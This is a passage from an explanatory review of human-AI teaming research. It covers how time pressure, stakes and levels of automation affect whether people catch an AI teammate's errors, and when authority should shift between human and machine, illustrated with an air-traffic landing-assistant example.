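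The 38 harmful changes were split evenly, 19 with the countdown and 19 without it, so there is no sign that time pressure made automation bias more frequent. But these numbers are too small to rule it out. Assuming the cases are independent, the data are compatible with time pressure almost halving the rate or nearly doubling it.

The evidence that time pressure made the bias more severe is weak. In the harmful cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely, so the standard error of the 8.4-point difference is about 6 points. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance, and Rosbach and colleagues report only descriptive statistics for it.

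### Three papers on the same 28 people

Two further papers appear to show time pressure having opposite effects on two other biases. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) found that it weakened confirmation bias, meaning that experts were less inclined to favour advice that matched their own mistaken estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) found that it strengthened anchoring, the tendency of a person's judgement to shift towards a number they have already seen.

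All three papers count as one experiment, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The 2026 paper describes itself as an extension of the automation bias study. The confirmation bias paper has the same 28 participants, mix of jobs, 20 images and change in the weight given to AI advice.

The two findings are also nearly the same result. The anchoring analysis estimated how strongly the AI's prediction influenced the expert's final answer, and this influence rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. The first step of the confirmation bias analysis measured how much the gap between the final answer and the AI's prediction grew as the AI's prediction moved further from the expert's first estimate. This slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under time pressure.

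Suppose an expert always gives the AI a fixed weight w:

final = (1 − w) × first + w × AI

If an expert gives the AI's prediction a weight of w, the gap between the final answer and that prediction is (1 − w) times the gap between the first estimate and the prediction. A slope of 0.65 means a weight of 0.35, and a slope of 0.56 means a weight of 0.44. Experts who gave all advice more weight, whether or not it agreed with them, would produce both results.

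Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce such a slope, so they ran a second analysis. The AI's influence was 0.60 when its prediction was close to the expert's mistaken estimate and 0.43 when it was further away, which is better evidence of confirmation bias. But they did not report this comparison separately for timed and untimed images, so the effect of time pressure on confirmation bias is still an open question.

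Experience mattered about as much as the countdown. The 2026 paper grouped the experts into four levels by years of work, and the weight they gave to AI advice was 0.06 lower with each level of experience. More than half of the participants had over 15 years of experience, so a team of beginners might rely on the AI more than they did.

### Hotel reviews with a time limit

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used a larger sample and a task with almost no inherent stakes. The researchers recruited 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged a review, saw the AI's answer and then made a final judgement. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

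Each participant completed eight reviews under each of three kinds of pressure. In the baseline condition, a correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50. The payment condition added a loss of $0.80 for each wrong answer. In the time condition, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

The researchers also divided participants into three groups. One saw only the AI's answer. Another saw the review with words highlighted by LIME, a technique that estimates which words influenced a model's answer. The last group read an explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whatever label the AI gave, so wrong answers came with fluent explanations too.

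To use advice well, people must accept it when it is correct and resist it when it is wrong. The experiment measured acceptance as how often people who started out wrong switched when the AI was right, and separately measured resistance as how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Resistance is the closer of the two measures to controllability.

| Explanation | Threat of losing money, compared with baseline | 30-second limit, compared with baseline |
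|---|---|---|
| None | Acceptance changed little; resistance fell by 6% | Acceptance changed little; resistance fell |
| Highlighted words | Acceptance rose; resistance stayed the same | Both fell |
| Written by ChatGPT | Acceptance fell by 5%; resistance fell by 8% | Both fell significantly |

In a statistical model covering all the groups, time pressure was associated with lower resistance and slightly lower accuracy, but had no clear overall effect on acceptance. Under pressure, ChatGPT's explanations no longer improved either kind of reliance.

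Under the time limit, people in both groups that saw explanations accepted less of the AI's correct advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. This fits Haduong and Smith's suggestion that people were rushing. They also suggest that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, and one participant reported going along with its answer in the timed rounds. But greater reliance alone would have led people to accept more of the correct advice as well as more of the wrong advice.

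Participants with a time limit rushed more than they needed to. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 seconds in the other conditions, so many of them could have worked at their usual pace and still met the deadline. A visible timer can evidently make people rush unnecessarily, and designers who add a countdown to an AI teammate's display should check for this effect.

The payment condition slowed participants down instead. They spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. This may be because people working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, barely better than guessing, so most participants had little basis for checking the AI however long they took. A controller who can look at the radar is in a better position. Extra time improves controllability only if the person has some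 way to test the AI's answer.

### When the advice arrives

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's is a common precaution against over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong), but it takes time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues compared showing people the AI's advice before they decided with showing it after they had made an initial decision, using a medical diagnosis task simplified for members of the public.

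Under time pressure, people who got the advice first were significantly faster than those who got it afterwards. Over-reliance on the later advice increased only marginally under pressure, though the researchers caution that this probably depends on how much time people had for each stage. Haduong and Smith report that the study also found that slowing down people who tended to over-rely on the AI could improve their performance under time pressure.

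A designer can protect the deciding step by asking the human for an independent judgement before showing the AI's recommendation, but the task may then take longer than the time available. If the landing assistant hid its recommendation for 15 seconds, an undisturbed controller who needed 30 seconds on average would now need 45. That delay would be acceptable in quiet traffic, but not in the emergency, when only 40 seconds are available.

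Earlier research on decision aids found mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less reliance in time-critical situations. Both effects are possible because consulting an aid takes time. A hurried person may accept a single number next to the image because adopting it is quicker than checking it, but may ignore advice that takes effort to read. Ignoring the advice would prevent errors caused by the AI, but it would also remove any protection the AI provides against human errors.

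### A human expert disguised as an AI

In the experiments on pathology, hotel reviews and diagnosis, one person received advice and made the final decision. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) studied teams whose members all act at once. Three members steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings, with one controlling left and right, one up and down, and one the speed.

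Ten teams had three people who were new to the task. Another twelve had two newcomers and "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was really a human expert who used a voice changer and controlled the speed. This setup, called a Wizard of Oz design, lets researchers study reactions to an AI without building one.

The teams with Alice passed fewer rings overall, even though she knew the task and her human counterparts did not. On easy rings, the difference was too small to detect (p = 0.44). The all-human teams did better on intermediate rings (p = 0.027) and hard ones (p = 0.049). People working with Alice pressed their controls more often and talked less. Their trust in her grew over three sessions, but the performance gap did not close.

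Extra control actions and less talk would be a bad combination in an emergency, because talking is one of the ways a team member learns that something is wrong. However, the experiment didn't test error correction, and Alice had no programmed faults to catch. The researchers made the rings harder by shrinking them and kept the same time limit for every trial, so the result concerns difficulty, not time pressure.

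There are also reasons to doubt that difficulty widened the gap. The difference was significant on hard rings and not on easy ones, but this does not prove that the two differences are unequal, especially with 22 teams. The hard rings always came last, and a trial ended as soon as the team missed a ring, so a team that failed early also lost the chance to score on the hard rings.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI. Alice was an expert who replaced a beginner, her voice was altered, and she was trained to behave consistently instead of learning alongside her teammates. A fairer comparison would put the same expert in every team and tell only half of the teams that she was an AI.

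### What a laboratory countdown leaves out

None of these experiments measures controllability in a real emergency, because none of them timed all four steps. Participants knew they had to judge the image or review in front of them, and the hotel review study included a practice round in which the AI was wrong. In Tempe, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of the test route when the operator needed to notice a failure. An experiment that directs people's attention to every decision leaves out noticing, the step that failed in Tempe, so it probably overestimates how many errors they would catch.

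Acting was also much easier in the laboratory. The pathologists typed a number and the online workers chose between two answers. A controller has to reach a pilot by radio, give an instruction and wait for the aircraft to respond.

The deadlines were softer than real ones too. The pathologists' image blurred after three-quarters of the countdown, but they could still submit an estimate after time ran out. The online workers could also answer late and lose only the bonus. These timers show how people judge advice when they feel hurried, but not how often a correct decision comes too late to be useful, which is the failure the time-budget formula describes.

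Time pressure at work also often has a different source. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually under pressure from the number of samples they have to assess, not from a countdown for each one. The controller in the fuel emergency also has several tasks at once. The participants in these studies had only one, and they faced the time limit repeatedly, so they could settle into a pace. In a rare emergency, a person gets one attempt, possibly after hours of routine work and perhaps while afraid that someone will die.

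Real teams have some advantages over the laboratory participants. Controllers train for emergencies, know their equipment and can ask a colleague for help, while most of the participants outside the pathology study were beginners. That training may help controllers understand an error and decide what to do faster, but only once they have noticed it.

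## Do people check an AI teammate more carefully when the stakes are higher?

Danger might restore some of the checking that time pressure prevents. A controller who knows that a jet is short of fuel has a strong reason to check the assistant's landing sequence carefully. A designer who relies on this is assuming that controllability increases when errors would do the most harm. If that assumption is wrong, the team has the least protection in the most dangerous situations.

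Even if people take more care when the stakes are higher, the increase would have to be very large to offset the greater harm. In the landing example, the controller catches 95% of the assistant's errors in quiet traffic, so the average error there causes 0.05 units of harm. An uncorrected error does 50 times as much harm in the fuel emergency, so the controller would have to catch 99.9% of errors to keep the average at 0.05 units.

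### Risk in the task and risk in the partner

"Risk" here can mean situational risk, the danger in the task itself, such as a jet running out of fuel, or relational risk, the danger of depending on this particular partner. Relational risk is high even on a quiet afternoon if the assistant was installed yesterday, but a ten-year record of good sequences makes it low even in an emergency.

Stuck and Tomlinson, who reviewed theories of trust in automation, argue that people need trust only when there is risk or they believe there is. Research on the subject is limited, but they report that both the presence of risk and perceived situational risk affected how people behaved towards the automation. Perceived relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust.

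Trust is ambiguous too, because it can mean what people say about a machine or what they do with it. The National Academies committee notes that many studies define trust as reliance or compliance, which makes it impossible to notice when people say one thing and do another. This can easily happen in a laboratory, where a participant who distrusts an aid may still accept its answer because checking takes effort and a mistake has no consequences. Behaviour matters more for safety, since a controller who expresses doubts about the assistant but never looks at the radar will not catch its errors.

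### Repairs at a virtual height of 70 metres

Researchers cannot put participants in real danger to see whether they check more, so Hösterey, in his doctoral research, simulated danger in a virtual-reality workplace. Participants wear a headset and walk around a real room, but they see themselves stepping out of a capsule onto a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. After a mistake the ramp starts to crack, and anyone who doesn't get back to the capsule in time falls for a second and a half before the picture turns white.

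In the first experiment, participants had to repair a transmitter on a planet whose changing atmosphere could damage the ramp. Before stepping out, they had to identify the current atmospheric condition from instrument readings and, if it was harmful, coat the ramp with the matching alloy. For 31 people, an automated aid only gave information, reporting whether there was a problem and narrowing six harmful conditions to three. For another 34, the aid made a recommendation, naming the exact condition and the coating mixture. Confirming a harmful condition took two readings in both groups, but people with the recommending aid could finish the job without looking at any. Everyone was told that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis. Each person did 32 repairs, half of them at each height.

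Participants rated the ramp as riskier at 70 metres, as intended. They reported the same trust in the aid at both heights, but people with the recommending aid looked at more of the necessary readings at 70 metres. People with the informing aid, who needed the readings anyway, looked at about the same share at both heights.

The danger narrowed the gap between the groups but didn't close it. People with the recommending aid checked less than the others by 0.94 standard deviations near the ground and by 0.69 at 70 metres. Their checking also declined over the session, although less so at 70 metres. Participants' sense of risk faded over the same period, most of all at 70 metres. A single session can't show how far it would fade in someone who has done a dangerous job for years, but the fading is a reason not to rely on fear as a permanent safeguard.

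The aid in this experiment was always right, so extra checking could not catch any errors in its advice. People with the recommending aid made more correct diagnoses than the others despite checking less. Because the experiment measured how much effort people put into checking, but not how many errors that effort would catch, it limits what we can conclude about controllability.

The analysis also excluded three people as statistical outliers because they never looked at a single reading to verify the aid at either height, including the virtual 70-metre drop. Excluding outliers is a normal way to keep them from distorting an average, but these are the people a safety engineer most needs to know about. They presumably had the recommending aid, since the other one left the diagnosis unfinished. If so, they were 3 of the 37 people in that group, or about 8%.

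In a follow-up study, *To (Dis)agree with Automation* (Onnasch, Hösterey and Fahrner, 2023), the automation also carried out the action. Some participants could veto what it was about to do, while others had to consent first. Participants again monitored the automation significantly more at 70 metres. The researchers found no overall difference between the veto and consent groups, although they had expected the veto group to check more because people who are about to object want good grounds for it.

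Hösterey also tested whether trust ratings can explain behaviour. If they can, people should rate a more reliable system higher, and those ratings should account for the change in how they use it. Only one measure, a single question about trust, fitted this pattern, and only when participants were at risk. He concludes that even under risk, ratings are a limited substitute for observing behaviour. An airport that wants to know whether its controllers check the assistant should therefore record what they look at before accepting a sequence, rather than rely on a questionnaire.

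### When a machine could hurt someone else

The people on the ramp risked only their own fall, but participants in a delivery game could harm bystanders (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021, *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*). The 43 participants decided 108 times whether to send a package by automated vehicle or manually. The setting was a warehouse, a city or a hospital, and in the hospital the package was a liver on its way to an operating room. Manual delivery always succeeded. The automated vehicle was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable, which participants could estimate from its record of errors.

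| What a failure could damage besides the vehicle | Share of deliveries delegated to the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

Participants delegated about half as often when people could get hurt as when only property was at risk. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. In interviews afterwards, participants said that no amount of money could justify harming someone. But participants delegated more when a failure could damage property than when it could damage only the vehicle, so higher stakes did not always reduce delegation.

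Refusing to delegate is different from checking. Liehner and colleagues found no evidence that the level of risk affected how long people took to decide, which was typically about four seconds. The averages also don't show how selective participants were. The vehicle was 100% reliable in a third of the trials, so someone who delegated only in those trials would have delegated 33% of the time, close to the 36% that participants averaged when people were in danger. Participants may have been selecting the safe cases, or they may have become warier of every machine regardless of its record. Only selecting the safe cases would help a controller tell a good landing sequence from a bad one.

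Each trial also included a recommendation on whether to automate, attributed to an engineer, a statistics program or an AI. The attribution had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the recommendation, so their reluctance to put bystanders at risk was not simply a dislike of AI advice.

Earlier studies with fictional dangers had mixed results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people relied less on an automated route planner when the route was supposedly hazardous. In Lyons and Stokes (2012), people doing a military navigation task had both an automated tool and a human adviser, and they favored the tool when the risk was high. But the adviser gave no reasons and contradicted the record of past attacks, which would make most people wary of any adviser.

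### Following a robot through smoke

Other evidence suggests that people in danger may follow a machine too readily. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), each participant first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task and saw how it behaved. Then artificial smoke and fire alarms simulated an emergency, and the participant had to choose whether to follow the robot's directions. The researchers had set out to learn whether people would trust a rescue robot at all, but afterwards they thought it might be more important to ask how to keep people from trusting one too much.

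The experiment is now ten years old, and people's expectations of robots may have changed. In the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024), a member of the original team, still reported that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations and rely on them when they should not. The talk is a summary, though, not an independent replication.

Overtrust does not appear in every dangerous setting. *Red or blue door* (2024) describes a simulated military search in a virtual maze, designed to test how people react when a robot fails them by mistake or by choice. The 75 participants followed the robot's advice so rarely that the researchers could not carry out their planned analysis.

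The evacuation and height experiments may have produced different results because checking is harder and more dangerous in an evacuation. On the ramp, a participant could open another reading at leisure, and it would settle the question. Someone in a smoky building has little time and may know no other way out, and checking whether the robot is right could mean walking towards the fire. Under those conditions, high stakes can push people to act instead of making them look more closely. *Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behavior in a driving simulator and a virtual factory, where some participants reacted so hastily that they ignored obvious visual cues and failed a task they could have completed.

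The evacuation experiment can't show how much the danger contributed, because the emergency differed from the ordinary task in urgency and in the decision people faced, as well as in the stakes. A fairer test would give people the same directions in the same building, with and without smoke.

### Accountability

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) states that people are less likely to accept AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions, partly because of concerns about accountability. This is plausible because a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may have to explain the decision to the patient's family, and blaming the AI would be a weak defence.

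The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the statement suggests. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote a review and collected no new data. The experiment they cite for the claim, by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), is about how much people over-rely on AI and the consequences, which is the opposite problem. The delivery game fits the claim that people hold back when lives are at stake, but none of its players could lose a job or a licence over a decision, so accountability is unlikely to be the reason they held back.

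Accountability could also make people more likely to accept the assistant's recommendations. A controller who wrongly overrides the assistant leaves a record of having ignored correct advice, while one who accepts a bad sequence can at least point to the recommendation. In the bank-loan experiment, people felt slightly more responsible alongside an AI than alongside a person, but feeling responsible could lead them either to check more carefully or to comply more. To find out which, researchers would have to keep the danger the same and change only whether participants must justify their decisions afterwards.

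### Refusing good advice

A drop in acceptance does not necessarily improve safety. Liehner and colleagues say under-reliance results from trusting a system less than its capabilities warrant. In their game, refusing was always safe because manual delivery never failed. Outside the game, a person who refuses the AI's advice has to choose an alternative, which may be wrong.

As an invented example, suppose the landing assistant is wrong 2% of the time in fuel emergencies, and a controller who works out the sequence alone is wrong 5% of the time. With ordinary care, the controller catches 60% of the assistant's errors and accepts all of its correct recommendations. With extra caution, the controller catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 20% of the correct recommendations. Suppose also that a controller who catches an error always replaces it with a safe sequence.

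| Unsafe sequences per 1,000 emergencies | Ordinary care | Extra caution |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is wrong and the controller misses it | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| The controller replaces good advice with an unsafe sequence | 0 | 9.8 |
| Total | 8.0 | 13.8 |

The cautious controller misses half as many of the assistant's errors but produces over 70% more unsafe sequences. Extra caution would improve safety here only if the controller rejected fewer than about 8% of the correct recommendations. The cautious controller would still score as safer on a test that counts only the AI errors people catch.

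In an emergency, a controller who rejects a good sequence also loses time rebuilding it while the pilot waits. The National Academies committee says it can be right to rely on an AI that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. For example, a controller might sensibly accept a slightly inefficient order for the ordinary traffic so they can concentrate on the jet that is short of fuel.

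Bad experiences can make under-reliance worse. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, a conspicuous error can teach people when to rely on an AI, but trust can also drop sharply after people see an AI make an error. A controller who caught one bad sequence last week may therefore reject a good one in today's emergency. Glawe (2025), who studies robots that work alongside people, reports that researchers have not agreed on the best way to restore trust after a failure.

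### Payments, simulated falls and professional responsibility

All of these experiments use a substitute for real stakes, and a serious topic does not make a decision serious for the participant. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed over 100 papers and found that most of the studies used tasks from areas like criminal justice, medicine and finance, but seldom recruited experts. When a member of the public guesses in a study whether a defendant will reoffend, a wrong guess sends nobody to prison. Lai, Chen and colleagues warn that findings about reliance in low-risk tasks may not hold in high-risk ones.

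Small payments give participants something real to lose, but the loss is trivial and falls on them. In Haduong and Smith's hotel review study, the threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first decision. A virtual drop feels more like danger, but participants know they can't get hurt and can take off the headset at any moment. The bystanders in the delivery game were fictional, so the game measures what people think is right when they lose nothing by doing it.

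Professional responsibility combines conditions that these experiments keep separate. A controller's mistake can kill other people and lead to an investigation on which the controller's career may depend. But controllers also face this danger every working day, and their sense of risk may have faded in a way that an hour in a headset can't reproduce. The pathology experts who worked against a countdown came closer to these conditions than most participants because they made the kind of judgement they make at work, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

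The substitutes also changed different behaviours. The payment threat affected how long people thought, the height affected how much evidence they looked at, and the danger to bystanders affected whether they used the machine at all. A designer can't convert one of these effects into another, or any of them into a value for controllability. The height experiments are the most relevant because they recorded checking directly. They suggest that people who feel in danger check somewhat more when checking is easy and they have time.

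Sometimes it is only possible to measure how carefully people check an AI teammate in calm, low-stakes trials. These trials probably underestimate checking in a real emergency that adds only danger, but they may overestimate it if the emergency also leaves people less time or gives them more work.

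## Who should decide, the human or the AI, as stakes and time change?

If a controller in a fuel emergency has little time to check the landing assistant's sequence, waiting for the controller's approval may add delay without adding much safety. The airport could let the assistant send instructions to the pilots by itself then. That would give the assistant authority (the right to decide or act without another team member's approval) when a mistake does the most harm.

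### Levels of automation

Authority comes in degrees, and engineers often describe them with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human does the whole job |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
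| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the human |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

The landing assistant has been at level 4 so far. Up to level 5, no landing sequence takes effect unless the controller acts. At level 6, a controller who is busy talking to a pilot approves the sequence by not reacting.

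*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four functions, each with its own level of automation: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. To choose the levels, a designer first considers how they would affect the human's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Under the paper's recommendations for future air traffic control, which Inagaki reproduces, reliable automation could do most of the collecting and analysing, but only low-risk decisions could be highly automated.

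These criteria tell a designer what to consider, but not how to weigh an AI's errors against the delay of asking a person.

### When to act and when to ask

Suppose an AI teammate has chosen an action and can either carry it out now or ask a person to review it first. Let a be the probability that the AI's choice is right and h the probability that the choice is right after review. Let L be the loss from a wrong choice and D the loss from waiting for the person.

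expected loss if the AI acts alone = (1 − a) × L

expected loss if it asks = (1 − h) × L + D

Acting alone is better when the first is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

(h − a) × L < D

The left side is the loss the review prevents. In a hypothetical example, the AI is right 90% of the time. A reviewer corrects 60% of its errors, which adds 6 percentage points to accuracy, but also changes about 1% of its correct choices to wrong ones, which subtracts about 1 point. Accuracy therefore rises from a = 0.90 to h = 0.95, so h − a is 0.05.

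If an error causes a loss of 1,000 units, the review prevents an expected loss of 50. The AI should ask for review if waiting causes a loss of 10 units and act alone if waiting causes a loss of 80. If time pressure reduces the share of errors the reviewer catches from 60% to 15%, the review adds 1.5 percentage points and still takes away 1, so h − a falls to 0.005 and the review prevents an expected loss of only 5 units. Acting alone is then better even when waiting causes a loss of 10. The experiments on time pressure don't show a drop this large.

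Dividing D by h − a gives the size of loss above which asking is worthwhile:

| Gain in accuracy from review (h − a) | Cost of waiting (D) | The AI should ask if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.005 | 80 | 16,000 |

High stakes are a reason for the AI to ask the human before acting, but an emergency often also leaves little time, which is a reason to act without asking. So danger alone doesn't settle who should decide.

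In some emergencies, the size of the stakes doesn't affect whether a review is worthwhile. If waiting could cause the same disaster as a wrong choice, D is a share of L. Suppose a review makes the choice 5 percentage points more likely to be right, but the delay adds 8 points to the chance that the jet runs out of fuel. Acting alone is then better whether L is a thousand units or a billion, because the benefit of the review and the harm from the delay are both proportional to L.

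A designer can sometimes avoid the dilemma by having the AI do something harmless while it waits. A self-driving car that can't reliably identify what is on the road can slow down while it alerts the operator. This lowers D because the car covers the remaining distance more slowly. A false alarm delays the trip by only a few seconds.

Review can also make decisions worse. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, who compared human-AI combinations with the better of the two working alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed the human alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54. In those cases h was lower than a on average, so asking would have been a mistake even if waiting had done no harm.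 These averages cover many different tasks, so they don't show whether a particular team should ask, but they are reason enough for a designer not to assume that h is higher than a.

### Missed failures and false alarms

The act-or-ask rule has a single loss for every kind of error, which is too simple when the task is to detect a failure. Missing a real engine fire costs far more than shutting down a healthy engine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, therefore compare the human and the automation on both kinds of error. Their criterion also includes the benefits of correct decisions, but with only the costs of errors, the expected loss for either one is:

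q × m × M + (1 − q) × f × F

Here q is the probability that a failure is present, m is the miss rate, f is the false alarm rate, M is the loss from a miss, and F is the loss from a false alarm. In the invented example below, M is 1,000 units and F is 10.

| | Human | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10% | 2% |
| False alarms | 1% | 5% |
| Expected loss if 1 check in 1,000 involves a failure | 0.20 | 0.52 |
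| Expected loss if 1 check in 100 involves a failure | 1.10 | 0.70 |

The human is the better choice when failures are rare, because the automation's false alarms add up. When failures are ten times as common, the automation becomes the better choice because its low rate of misses matters more, even though neither performs any differently. A change of context can therefore change who should decide even if the stakes and the time available stay the same.

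Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this analysis considers only the accuracy of the choice, and they credit Inagaki with a related analysis that includes the time window.

### An engine failure during take-off

In Inagaki's example, an aircraft is accelerating down the runway when an alert indicates an engine failure. Each take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1. If it has reached V1, the pilot should continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing.

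The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and start to stop the aircraft. An airliner travelling at 140 knots covers about 72 metres of runway every second, so stopping can be safe at one moment and send the aircraft off the end of the runway if begun two seconds later. In his original 2000 paper, Inagaki notes that inappropriate decisions to stop led to overrun accidents every year.

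His model includes several complications. The alert may be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can look like an engine failure, so the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. Wrong and late decisions have costs that vary with the circumstances. Inagaki calculates the expected loss, given that an alert has gone off, for different ways of assigning authority:

- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
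- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. In the terms of the act-or-ask rule, D climbs steeply as the aircraft approaches V1, and h falls because a hurried pilot is more likely to misread the alert. He calls this a proof, but it is a proof about a model, and the speed at which authority should shift depends on the model's assumed probabilities and losses.

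An alternative is to improve the display and leave the pilot in charge. A conventional display reads "Engine failure", which the pilot must interpret as "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, and pilots sometimes get this wrong. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, showed experimentally that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But according to Inagaki, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority moved between the human and the computer.

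The computer can fail too. Inagaki warns that if pilots have to watch it constantly in case it wrongly takes over, they have one more task.

### What happens to people who rarely act

A team that lets its AI act alone whenever the rule favours it may end up with a human who can't take over when the AI fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automating industrial processes can expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Operators must still handle abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the work, but automation takes away the routine practice that would prepare them.

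Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues examined this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which the National Academies committee quotes. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. These harms were most likely when the automation went beyond helping people analyse information and chose the action for them.

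The committee similarly expects the fewest problems from AI that helps people understand events, and the most from AI that handles an entire function, from gathering data to taking action. Intermediate levels of automation left people more aware than full automation did, but generally not aware enough to overcome those problems.

Because of this effect, h depends on how often the AI has acted alone before, and a designer who applies the act-or-ask rule to each decision separately will miss this dependence. Suppose that letting an AI act alone on 1,000 routine decisions saves 3 units each, or 3,000 in total. Over the same period, the AI fails 10 times and a person has to take over, and each unsuccessful takeover loses 1,000 units. People who still make the routine decisions recover from 90% of the failures, while people who have stopped making them recover from only 50%. Letting the AI act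 alone therefore leads to four more unsuccessful takeovers, which lose 4,000 units. The team ends up 1,000 units worse off, even though the AI was right to act alone on each routine decision considered separately.

The team could return some of the routine decisions to people. Giving back a tenth of them would lose 300 units in this example, and it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of recovery by more than 3 percentage points. The National Academies committee cites studies in which periods of manual control reduced workload, kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. An FAA design standard requires that users have an active and meaningful role at every level of automation, on the grounds that they can't stay aware of a system's state passively.

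Researchers dispute how strongly the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning write that models of this kind were of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. They later reported that the trade-off was absent in complex work settings. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the work did not properly test the effect.

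If a study finds no difference between levels of automation, experienced crews may stay aware at any level, or the levels may have been too similar or the failures too mild to reveal a difference. A convincing test would first show that the higher level helps in routine work, then give trained crews a failure they must recover from by themselves.

Other critics reject the scales of automation levels altogether. According to the National Academies committee, they object that the scales are unscientific, assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The researchers Kaber and Endsley reply that levels can change during a task and that designers have to choose how to divide control in any case. This is a good reason to keep the scales as a vocabulary, but it doesn't answer Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning do agree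 with Kaber that research should move from artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments. Until it does, a designer can treat some loss of awareness as likely, though its size is unknown, and measure it in the people who will do the job.

### Agreeing on authority in advance

If the right level depends on the situation, authority must be able to shift between the human and the AI while the team is working. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee argue that a fixed division of tasks suits controlled settings like a production line, but not uncertain ones that demand many decisions on the spot.

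One method is a working agreement, in which the team sets explicit rules before the task for who may or must do what, and under which conditions. At the airport it might read, "When a pilot reports a fuel shortage, the assistant may delay other aircraft by up to five minutes without approval. It may not instruct the aircraft that is short of fuel." The controller knows before the shift what the assistant will do, and nobody has to negotiate during the emergency.

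In a closely related method, the "playbook", an operator picks a preset pattern of behaviour for the machine, much as a sports team calls a play. In the studies that the National Academies committee reviews, playbooks reduced workload even in situations that the plays did not fit well. A play also gives the team a standard for judging the machine's performance. As of 2022, however, nobody had combined playbooks with deep learning, and the committee warns that operators who delegate this much may be slower to notice that they need to intervene.

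The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system shows how an agreement can take time into account. Inagaki describes three of its modes. In the first, the operator controls everything, and in the second, the system prepares the weapon but a person has to press the fire button. In the third, the ship's defences act on their own, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. People accept the risk of letting the defences act alone when they choose that mode, before the missiles arrive.

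### Letting the situation trigger the change

Authority can also shift automatically in response to an event, such as an engine failure, or a measurement of the person, such as heart rate or declining performance. Events are the simplest to use, but the same event can overload one operator and barely trouble another. Measurements account for these differences, but a decline in performance shows up only after the person needed help. A model that predicts overload could trigger the shift sooner, if it were accurate enough.

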